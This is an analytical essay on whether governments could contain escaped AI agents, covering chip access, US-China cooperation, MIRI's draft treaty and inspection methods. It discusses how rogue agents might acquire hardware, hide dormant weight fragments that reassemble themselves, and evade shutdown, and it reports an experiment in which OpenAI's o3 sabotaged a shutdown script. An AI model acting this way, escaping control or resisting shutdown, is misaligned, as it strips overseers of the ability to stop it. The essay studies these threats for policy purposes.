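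METR has since given a lot of attention to dangers inside AI companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) listed its areas of work for late 2025 as assessing the risk of loss of control across the industry, predicting the abilities that could lead to it, and measuring how well automated monitors work. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* discusses METR's May 2026 study of whether AI agents could start "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. An agent that did so would use its developer's chips without permission, and would not have to earn money or find somewhere to hide abroad. Other researchers still treat replication as a separate risk. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests whether agents will copy themselves when an automated process keeps shutting down the services they run.

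### Whether the world could starve rogue AIs of chips

When Nvidia's H100 was still the standard chip for AI data centres, AI safety researchers debated online whether governments could stop agents about as capable as people if they got loose. One participant thought that shutting down every agent might be difficult even with a concerted effort. The world had a great many untracked chips, including the graphics cards in gaming computers, and the agents could buy them through intermediaries or fake start-ups. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, another country might keep looser ones to attract business. Insurgent groups and hacker networks have proved very hard to eliminate, even for opponents with far more resources, and the participant thought it plausible that scattered agents would survive too.

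Another participant said they had rented three servers the week before, each with eight H100s, without any identity check. A third estimated that a very large model, with 10 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, would fit on 20 such servers, or 160 chips. The servers would have to exchange about 32 kilobytes per token. A connection of one gigabyte per second could carry around 30,000 tokens a second, and perhaps half that in practice, which would keep the chips at 20% to 25% of their capacity. The participant called the result borderline. But if the estimate is roughly right, the agents would not need the fast internal links of a purpose-built AI data centre, and the servers could be in different buildings.

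The sceptics thought the agents would struggle to grow. The more work they did, the more traces they would leave. Governments might not be able to prevent the crimes that funded the agents, but they could make it harder to spend the money on computing power. The agents would also have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories while using a small fraction of the chips. Most people could rent a server, so an agent that could do so might still be far from the expert hacking that would make it a serious threat.

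The two sides were closer than they first seemed. The participant who compared the agents to insurgents did not expect them to get even 5% of the world's chips, and thought the agents' position would get worse as manufacturers and governments took more care over newer chips. One sceptic accepted that an agent would need the skills of a decent software engineer, which most people lack, but stood by the overall argument. The two sides still disagreed about how hard it would be to get rid of the last few clusters.

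The comparison with hacker networks only partly favours rogue agents. Many hacker groups last because a government protects them or leaves them alone. Rogue agents might find such a country too, but its government would be sheltering something that could turn against it. People can also hide without electricity or computers, whereas an agent has to pay for both as long as it runs.

The United States is already tightening the supply of chips for other reasons. On 16 November 2026, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that a new US rule restricts chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Such rules can slow the growth of a rogue network, but they do much less to a network that already has its chips, because chips keep working for years after they are sold.

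### What a surviving copy could do

People may still have control even if they can't recall every copy. A surviving copy may be too weak to do much harm, too slow to keep up with the people hunting it, or unable to pay for more hardware.

The models that people download most often are small, so someone will probably always have a copy, but they are also the least capable. A model the size of Kimi K3 is harder to run. Even at half a byte per parameter, its two trillion parameters take up a terabyte of memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two of them. Few hobbyists have that hardware, but a small company or a criminal gang could rent it. The cost of hardware therefore limits how many capable copies can run much more than it prevents any one copy from running.

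Whether a single copy matters depends on the harm. Rogue agents would need many chips and would have to keep improving to compete with governments or large companies. But one copy is enough to help somebody make a biological weapon, or to find an unrepaired flaw in hospital software. Limiting the copy's access to chips does little to prevent harms like these. It matters more that defenders get the same ability first and use the time to prepare, which is one reason *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for testing how far people could misuse a model before its developer releases the weights.

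Getting rid of the last copies might also do more harm than living with them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as fairly straightforward while an AI system is confined to data centres. For one that has spread across personal computers, it suggests research into measures such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. Gruetzemacher discusses a proposal for "hunter/killer" AI agents that would track down rogue ones, but warns that they would probably need to be as unconstrained as their targets. The only sure method he describes is to leave the containment measures in place indefinitely. Few governments would keep networks switched off for years because of a copy that might be on a disk somewhere. They would more likely treat it like computer viruses, which nobody has eradicated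 and most organisations manage to live with.

That approach is safest while authorised developers keep improving their models, because an old copy then falls further behind every month. If governments agreed to slow AI development, rogue agents able to improve themselves could start to catch up. The sceptics replied that governments able to agree on a slowdown could also agree to cut off the agents' access to chips. One participant accepted that this would reduce the danger, but still guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown about 20% less likely to work.

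## The view that only agreement between rival powers can keep control

Some people think control depends on agreement between rival powers, because a government that can't reach a copy of an AI system on its rival's territory can still ask the rival to switch it off. The US government can lawfully stop the copies in Virginia and China's can stop those in Guizhou, so together they could stop both. Gruetzemacher sees two ways to deal with a system that has established itself worldwide. Either governments coordinate, or some of them violate other countries' sovereignty.

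The argument also depends on the rival having a reason to help, which it does if the agent has escaped everyone's control and threatens its host too. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, applies this reasoning to China. The Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. On this account, the two governments need to understand the danger but not to trust each other.

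The think tank also suspects that Beijing worries more about a US company rushing out a dangerous model than about Chinese developers, which Beijing believes it has under control. If so, the two countries' interests only partly overlap. Beijing would have good reason to want warnings and explanations from Washington, but less reason to accept limits at home.

### Who holds this view

Three Americans spent six days in China in April 2026, shortly before a summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Steven Kelly is a retired FBI agent who served on the National Security Council staff, Mark Beall directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI centre, and Karson Elmgren studies China at a US research institute. In *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) describe telling audiences in Shanghai and Beijing that neither country can manage the risks of AI alone, and that working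 together on them "is not a concession". They came home convinced that there was a basis for structured talks. Their evidence comes from conversations on the trip, some of them private, with people who were willing to meet them, so it is better evidence about Chinese experts than about the Chinese leadership.

Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since 2019. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) draws on these talks. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, writes that experts on both sides increasingly think some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the centre, counts loss of control among these risks and wants the two countries to see each other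 as "co-risk bearers". Sun would start with less sensitive subjects, expecting little openness about nuclear and other strategic weapons because verification is difficult and trust is low.

The most detailed plans come from a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that believes superintelligence (AI smarter than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. Yet even MIRI's Scher and Thiergart (2024) allowed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that cooperation might not be necessary. They noted that if the United States kept its lead through chip controls and very strong security for model weights, US regulation alone could cover the most advanced AI, at least for a while. That period would probably be short, because Chinese open-weight models are close behind.

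Governments seem to agree more about some AI dangers than others. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a security institute in Geneva, lists four that appear in the policies of very different states: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot reliably predict or control. The last is the most disputed, and it is also the danger for which a joint shutdown would be most useful. A government that fears terrorists will use chatbots may still doubt that it will ever have to help a rival stop an AI agent that has escaped control.

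### Four levels of cooperation

Supporters of this view want very different amounts of cooperation, from a telephone line to a worldwide ban on training large models.

| Level | What the governments would do | What they would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other | Report dangerous incidents and answer questions about them | Some secrecy |
| Agreed emergency procedures | Settle in advance who acts, on what evidence and how quickly | Some freedom to decide during a crisis |
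| Joint shutdown | Stop the same systems at about the same time | Services at home that depend on the same machines |
| Limits on development | Restrict training, chips and research | Part of their AI industry, and privacy from inspectors |

Warnings are the least demanding level. The Center for American Progress proposed an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, while acknowledging that similar lines between Washington and Beijing have a mixed history. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up in September 2026 also belongs at this level. Kelly has contributed a method for spotting early signs of loss of control, which his institute adapted from intelligence work.

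A warning can prevent a mistake, though it stops nothing by itself. Xiao worries that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments will struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an agent running in Shanghai broke into a US power company, a call from Beijing might keep Washington from retaliating, but it would have to come very quickly. GCSP suggests 72 hours as a common deadline for companies to report serious incidents, in line with a New York law. That may be reasonable for a company informing its regulator, but it is a long time when an agent is copying itself.

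Agreed emergency procedures are meant to save time. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an escape when a system is capable but has not yet spread, and still depends on computers that the authorities can identify. Governments could easily use up this period negotiating over who should do what, so he wants them to agree beforehand on how to shut systems down in several countries at once and how to cut the links between national networks. He draws on existing safeguards whose triggers are chosen before an emergency, including the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor automatically.

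Choosing a trigger for AI would be harder, because there is no single measurement like a share price. The Center for American Progress wants the US and Chinese governments to define a "genuine security threat" from AI. It takes the phrase from a post by China's state broadcaster, which contrasted such threats with technological competition. A broad definition would tempt each government to demand that the other shut down its most successful products, while a narrow one might not cover a real emergency.

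The top level, limits on development, is meant to reduce the chance that a shutdown is needed. Proposals range from a ban to a modest slowdown. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier". OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, but it did not define how pacing would work. The Center for American Progress also wants the United States and China to publish their research on keeping AI under control. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing even if China did not, because safer Chinese models would be less likely to cause a disaster.

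These levels could follow one another. MIRI's plan begins with joint declarations and chip tracking, then adds secure communication channels, confidential yearly disclosures and advance notice of large training runs. Legal limits come only later. GCSP similarly points out that cooperation on civil aviation and nuclear safety grew out of narrow, practical measures. But two governments that set up a hotline may be content to stop there.

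### What a joint shutdown would take

If Washington and Beijing both wanted to stop the same escaped AI agent, they would first have to find the computers it was running on. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, by researchers at MIRI, suggests tracing the agent's internet address, or using watermarks and other tools that recognise AI-written text. Each country would have part of the information needed. A US company might see attacks coming from an address in China, while only the Chinese internet provider knew which customer was using it. The researchers warn that finding every copy could be "effectively impossible" even with full cooperation.

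The search would go faster if governments already knew where the chips were. The same paper grades how ready various tools are. Governments could start tracking shipments from manufacturers and inspecting data centres at any time, since neither faces technical obstacles. Gathering chips into a small number of declared data centres would take significant work. According to the paper's 2025 assessment, chips that securely report their own location did not yet exist even as working prototypes.

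Next, each government has to halt the data centres on its own territory. This is the easiest step, apart from the timing. If the United States acted an hour before China, the agent could move its work to Chinese servers in that hour, so both governments would need to be ready before either began.

The governments also have to stop the agent from getting new machines. Cloud companies, banks and freelance-work websites could check who their customers are, or at least that they are human. Companies could look for weaknesses in their software and repair them before an agent found them, and public campaigns could discourage people from helping rogue AIs. Exchanges, power companies and suppliers would need safeguards to keep an attack on one system from bringing down others. Weak checks in any one country would make the checks in other countries less effective.

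If all this failed, the governments could turn to last-resort measures such as cutting off parts of the electrical grid. That would be a lot to ask of governments that have agreed only to share information, because each would be harming its own citizens, possibly based on evidence from a rival.

### Containing a system and eliminating it

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. In Class 0, the authorities isolate a system or shut down at most one data centre. In Class 1, they turn off groups of data centres, split or disconnect networks, and disable robots. In Class 2, they shut down power and industrial production on a wide scale, which would probably cut billions of people off from medical care, food or water. Gruetzemacher would reserve Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose control of their future, and require very strong evidence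 and approval from the highest political level.

He expects the jump from one data centre to many to be abrupt, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many. International agreement would therefore matter most in Class 1. A single country can usually handle a Class 0 incident alone. In Class 2, the cost of acting is so high that governments might well disagree about whether to act, even if they had signed an agreement.

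The right response also depends on whether the AI system is deliberately resisting control. If it is, Gruetzemacher wants each measure to stay in force until the authorities confirm that the threat is gone. If the harm is accidental, as when many AI systems react to one another too fast for people to follow, automatic cut-offs can break the connections and then reset quickly. Governments could begin building these cut-offs now. They are also less politically difficult, so a pact covering accidents might be easier to sign.

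Containing a system means taking away its ability to act, while eliminating it means making sure that no copy can start again. In Gruetzemacher's hypothetical example of a dormant copy, a system splits its weights among many people's home devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that governments are lifting their emergency measures, it puts the pieces back together. Such a large model might run very slowly on home devices.

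The two governments would therefore have to agree on when to switch their machines off and also when to switch them back on. The second decision may be harder, because each country loses money and perhaps lives every day it is offline, and the one that reconnects first gets its economy back first. If it reconnected before the other had finished cleaning its machines, both could face the same agent again. Each might also suspect the other of keeping a copy of the agent to study.

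### MIRI's draft agreement between the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to do it safely. The MIRI team admit that there is no political will for it yet, that they are not experts in international law, and that many of their numbers are guesses.

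MIRI's draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. For runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, a developer would have to hand over its code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written permission from on-site US and Chinese inspectors. Anyone could do smaller runs freely. The ban is strict enough that it would have outlawed the training of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model that took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. One of the thresholds in China's draft export controls is a hundred times higher than MIRI's limit, and crossing it only triggers a licence requirement.

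Existing models could keep running, including the 50 to 100 that were above the limit by mid-2025. Many have public weights, so the researchers do not think governments could stop people from using them. They would instead cap further training of these models at 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, so that nobody could improve them much.

To enforce the limits, each country would have 120 days to place every large group of AI chips in a facility declared to the treaty's technical body. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The researchers chose 16 because that many H100s would need about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned, with inspectors and cameras. Owners of smaller groups would often have to move their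 chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If inspectors could not tell what chips were doing, the owner would have to turn them off.

The draft also bans research into training powerful AI with fewer calculations, which would otherwise soon make the limits ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered ordinary computers.

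The United States and China would run the treaty through a council on which each has a veto. Any member country could request a surprise inspection, and the country concerned would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously, so as the draft stands, either power could block inspections on its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having each power run its own intelligence effort and promise not to hide AI facilities from the other's satellites.

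If a country broke the rules and sanctions failed, other members could take "Protective Actions", which include carrying out sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members would promise in advance not to treat such an attack as an act of aggression. It is hard to imagine either Washington or Beijing keeping that promise after the other had bombed one of its data centres.

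This treaty would be much better at preventing new systems than at stopping those already running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that their limits cover training and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive. They thought this acceptable partly because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research very much. By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a leading laboratory had said that AI was already helping to automate the development of its successors. The chip limit also leaves a gap, because an owner would not have to declare sixteen H100s, which could just about run a model the size of Kimi K3.

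### Checking for hidden chips

Each government would want proof that the other was complying with any agreement. Foreign inspectors have several ways to look for undeclared chips. Which methods work depends largely on the size of the cluster, or group of connected chips. The table gives Scher and colleagues' estimates.

| Cluster size, in H100s | Time it needs to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup> calculations | When authorities would have it registered | Most useful methods for foreign inspectors |
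|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About a day | Day 1 | Satellites, power use, sales records, site visits, informants |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, informants |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, informants |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, informants |

Satellites can identify large data centres by their size, their heat and the power lines that feed them. They are little use for finding clusters of far fewer than 1,000 chips, and they may not be able to distinguish a data centre from another building that uses as much electricity. MIRI's researchers suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to check that none is being used to house chips.

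Sales records can help find clusters of every size because a handful of companies make and sell almost all AI chips, but they miss smuggled chips. The researchers estimate that China had already received between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s, which would be enough for many hidden clusters. Site visits can confirm what a facility contains, but only if inspectors know where to go and the host lets them in. Informants can reveal secrets that satellites would miss, including a government's own projects. Whether any come forward depends on their courage and on what they expect to happen to their families, so the draft offers them asylum.

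The researchers' schedule registers most clusters at about the time they would become able to break the training limit. That is sensible for a treaty about training, although the schedule allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's own deadline of 120 days. The schedule gives much less protection against an escaped agent, which can do harm as soon as it is running.

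Inspectors also need to know what declared chips are being used for. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which operators log all their work and inspectors rerun a sample to check the log. The reruns would have to happen in a data centre that both countries trusted with their secrets, which would be hard to arrange. Inspectors could try to infer the work from how much power the chips draw, but a government could probably deceive them.

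A simpler idea is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. They could still answer users' questions, because text takes up little data, but they could not efficiently join a large training run. Engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see anyone's code. Slow links would not help catch a rogue agent, though, because a running agent looks much like any other model answering questions. To monitor running models, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights locked inside a data centre and watching it closely. This cannot work for weights that are already public.

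Developers might also evade the limits by training one model across many sites, each with perhaps 5,000 chips or fewer. Scher and Thiergart consider this a serious problem, which is one reason they would track chips rather than search for data centres. In 2024 they thought that most of the methods they had studied would need years of research, but that governments willing to admit inspectors could begin sooner.

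These gaps matter most when a government is hiding the chips. If an agent had escaped into a cluster of 50 chips in Chengdu, the Chinese police would want to find it, and they could search company records, question technicians and raid the building. The United States would mainly have to pass on what it knew. If the Chinese army had put the same 50 chips there, no method in the table would be sure to find them. An agreement to hunt escaped agents therefore needs much less verification than an agreement to limit development. People who prefer to rely on national strength insistently ask how likely either side would be to cheat.

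### Countries outside an agreement

A country that stayed out of an agreement could shelter AI systems that the members wanted to stop. It might do this for money, to annoy a larger power, or because its government was too weak to know what was running on its territory. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused AI development alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without making anyone else do so, they estimated that another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

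Their main answer is to keep chips away from non-members. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print them. Under the draft, countries that join would get access to chips. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to anyone outside, and countries that stay out could also face sanctions and visa bans. Taiwan's status is awkward because China claims the island. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the treaty behind them, through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the researchers suggest doing the same for AI.

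Before leaving, a member would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The researchers also mention stronger guarantees, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips. They concede that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Against a country that did the same with AI, the draft again relies on sabotage and, ultimately, military force.

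Denying chips would work better against a country trying to build superintelligence than against one sheltering agents. Building superintelligence would probably take many thousands of chips, and the country would have to keep buying more, while sheltering a few agents might take a few dozen chips already in the country. Members could reduce the harm by cutting network links to the country, one of the measures Gruetzemacher wants governments to negotiate in advance, but this would also cut off its innocent residents.

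Joint pressure from the United States and China would still be much stronger than pressure from one of them. A small country that defies one great power can usually turn to the other for trade, chips and diplomatic support. If both powers wanted an AI agent stopped, the agent would have far fewer places to run. This is perhaps the best reason to think an agreement between the two could work before most other countries joined.

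### The Manchester Compact

Britain is trying to bring in a wider group. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI, and called for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would have four "guardrails":

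- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, is to publish proposed standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. The institute has doubts about how well anyone could meet them now. It has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

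So far the compact is a set of principles. The proposal does not specify whether to "step in" means that a developer halts its own model, that a government orders it to, or that several governments act together. It has no limits on training, no inspections, no penalties and no procedure for stopping a system that runs in several countries. It also leaves open whether the compact would be legally binding and who would choose the independent experts, which would be a sensitive decision if an American were to examine a Chinese developer's unreleased model. The promise to report incidents belongs to the lowest level of cooperation, while the promise to step in could grow into emergency procedures if the standards specified what it requires.

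In September, Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) that Burnham had presented Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. The G20 includes the United States and China, so a British text would at least reach the two governments that matter most. But TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reported that in early September all the members, including those two, supported a US-led position that governments should be cautious about creating new AI regulators. The Center for American Progress thinks the principles Washington put forward that week leave room for new rules on genuinely new problems, such as loss of control. The British guardrails might be compatible with those principles, since existing bodies could do much of the work, but an international inspectorate like the one in MIRI's draft would be much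 harder to reconcile with them.

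## The view that states should rely on their own strength

Some people think a government should never rely on a rival's promise for its safety. If two rivals agreed to limit AI and only one kept its word, that one would hold back its own companies while the other moved ahead, perhaps too far to catch. On this view, a government is safer if it leads in AI, protects its own networks and can punish an attack.

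A state can start building its own strength without a rival's consent, whereas a treaty might take years to negotiate. Strength is also useful against a system that the rival runs on purpose, but whether it helps against an escaped agent is less obvious.

### The argument that China would cheat

The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, published a blunt case against any AI treaty in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give two reasons why Beijing might want one. First, they argue, it intends to cheat. US law would make American companies more or less comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China did. Second, China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down while it sped up.

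They cite several kinds of past conduct. China, they say, has enjoyed the benefits of trade agreements while using state power to stop its partners from enforcing its obligations. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of Chinese tender documents found at least eleven organisations seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. And in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to spy on about thirty targets. The tool did 80% to 90% of the work by itself, and about four of the break-ins succeeded. (Most of these examples come from a part of the article that, as Dodge and Hochberg disclose, Claude largely wrote.)

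Only the trade agreements were promises China made. The chip rules were American rules that China never agreed to. The spying shows that China will use AI against other countries, which is a good reason to defend against it, but spying does not break an arms-control treaty. The article's examples of states cheating on such treaties are Germany after the First World War and the Soviet Union. Its evidence shows that an unchecked Chinese promise would be a poor basis for US security. It does not show that China would break every kind of AI agreement, including one to catch an AI agent that was also attacking Chinese banks.

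### Whether inspectors could check an AI treaty

Arms control usually works by counting weapons and limiting their number. Dodge and Hochberg think this cannot work for AI, because the same model can do legal work, write scam emails and help design proteins without any change an inspector could see. Missiles are also easy to tell apart from civilian goods, whereas the chips and models an army needs are much the same as those a bank needs. They add that an agreement can spread the technology it is meant to contain. After President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the United States and others shared nuclear materials and training for peaceful purposes, and some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

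Supporters of an agreement can reply that the United States and the Soviet Union were enemies and still limited their weapons. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, each restricted its defences against the other's missiles. The Soviet Union violated the treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. US satellites found it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to take the radar down. Under another treaty, signed in 1987, inspectors watched the two countries destroy almost 2,700 missiles. That treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

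This history suggests that a treaty can be worth having even if one side sometimes breaks it, if the other side finds out in time. But a copy of a model's weights is much harder to find than a radar the size of a large building, and much easier to move abroad. The comparison works better for big data centres, which satellites can see, than for small clusters. The German example also points to a problem that better inspection would not solve. As Dodge and Hochberg themselves say, the other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to do anything about it.

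They want the United States and its allies to deny AI to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as broadly as possible, rather than seek a treaty. The ban would cover chips (including those already sold), cloud access, software, intellectual property and the movement of skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's hold on these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years, and think good policy could make it ten. Meanwhile, they want the United States to develop AI as fast as it can.

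The proposal depends on some of the same abilities that Dodge and Hochberg doubt a treaty could have. To keep chips away from China, US officials have to know where chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement now lets some through. If officials could fix that, they would also be better able to check an agreement. The proposal's real advantage is that it does not need access to Chinese data centres, but it does nothing about the chips and models China makes for itself.

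### The argument from racing

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down together. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump did not. According to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), Trump wanted to keep the US lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins", and said that winning would help to deal with the risks. The next day he called the warnings "a hoax".

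The US lead over China in AI is short. In June, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, put it at six to nine months and warned that the US could lose it through too much regulation (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). In October, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put it at about six months and cautioned against staying ahead at the expense of safety (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026).

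If the US lead over China is six months, a six-month US pause could erase it. Many people who want an agreement accept this, and the MIRI team behind the draft treaty made much the same estimate. But this is only an argument against pausing alone. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, called for "mutual slowing" by the United States and China. If both slowed equally, the United States would stay ahead, and a secret Chinese project would have to make up six months of progress before anyone noticed it. That gives the United States some margin for error, but not a comfortable one, because intelligence agencies could easily take six months to find a hidden project and persuade politicians that it was real.

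A lead also does not stop a rival's system from escaping. A Chinese agent six months behind the best US model could still break into US hospitals. The leading country will also probably be the first to build an agent that can escape its own developer. Dodge and Hochberg touch on this problem when they cite a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that finding a way to control the spread of such systems is "incredibly important". But denying chips to China would not help contain an American agent.

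Still, a lead can give defenders time. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that was 27 years old. The company gave selected defenders access first. Dodge and Hochberg complain that this only delayed the danger, but a delay of several months is valuable if people use it to repair the software. Theft could shorten the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that well-resourced states can get at the secrets of most AI laboratories, so a country that develops AI faster than it improves its security may be advancing its rival's AI too.

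People who want the United States to win also disagree about how. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the White House was judging the race largely by US companies' share of the world market. Sriram Krishnan, one of its AI advisers, argued that selling older chips to China slowed Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei by taking revenue from them. Dodge and Hochberg would stop those sales. Restricting US models is similarly disputed. Sacks defended the June order against Anthropic, but after the White House also asked OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, he warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). A government that feels it is in a race may therefore hesitate to give orders to its own developers, which is the strongest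 control it has.

### Chinese distrust of American proposals

Chinese critics, with some reason, read Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. In it, Amodei also asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of foreign data centres, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). He thought these measures could significantly widen the US lead over the next three to five years, but he also wrote that slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this combination contradictory in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times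 blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

Other Chinese analysts go further. In Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that US companies will carry on at full speed, because each wants only its competitors to slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, thinks US politicians and technology companies both treat AI as the key to keeping American dominance, whatever they say about safety.

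Global Times is a state-backed newspaper that chooses which experts to quote, so these articles are better evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to hear than of what its leaders privately believe. A DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, expressed a similar distrust on a personal blog. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu as feeling that there is "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", since other companies would carry on anyway.

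Dodge and Hochberg and their Chinese counterparts therefore each suspect the other side of using a slowdown to gain an advantage. The Chinese critics object that a slowdown by both countries would preserve the US lead, while Dodge and Hochberg fear that the United States would lose its lead if it alone slowed down. Neither objection has much force against an agreement to hunt down escaped agents, because that would barely affect the US lead. Each government might still worry about what the other would learn during the hunt.

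### Defence at home

A government can also reduce the harm that AI systems do on its own territory, wherever the systems come from. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that this could decide which country gains most from AI. Jackson expects damaging accidents to become normal as companies connect AI agents to systems that are already complex. In a Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

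In this argument, the first country to build very advanced AI receives the benefits gradually over many years, and every accident, attack and breakdown reduces them. A country that gets there later but recovers from incidents faster could end up better off. Jackson takes civil defence and the preparations for terrorism after 2001 as models, and thinks that firms, local governments and individuals can all contribute.

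Preparing for attacks at home is the most useful part of relying on national strength, because it works whether an agent has escaped or a rival is directing it. Repaired software is harder to break into, and a hospital that can work without its network for a week will survive either kind of attack. These preparations would also make a joint shutdown less painful, and so easier for governments to agree to. But they don't stop the agent, which could keep attacking from abroad and improving while the defenders patched their own systems.

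### Deterrence by sabotage

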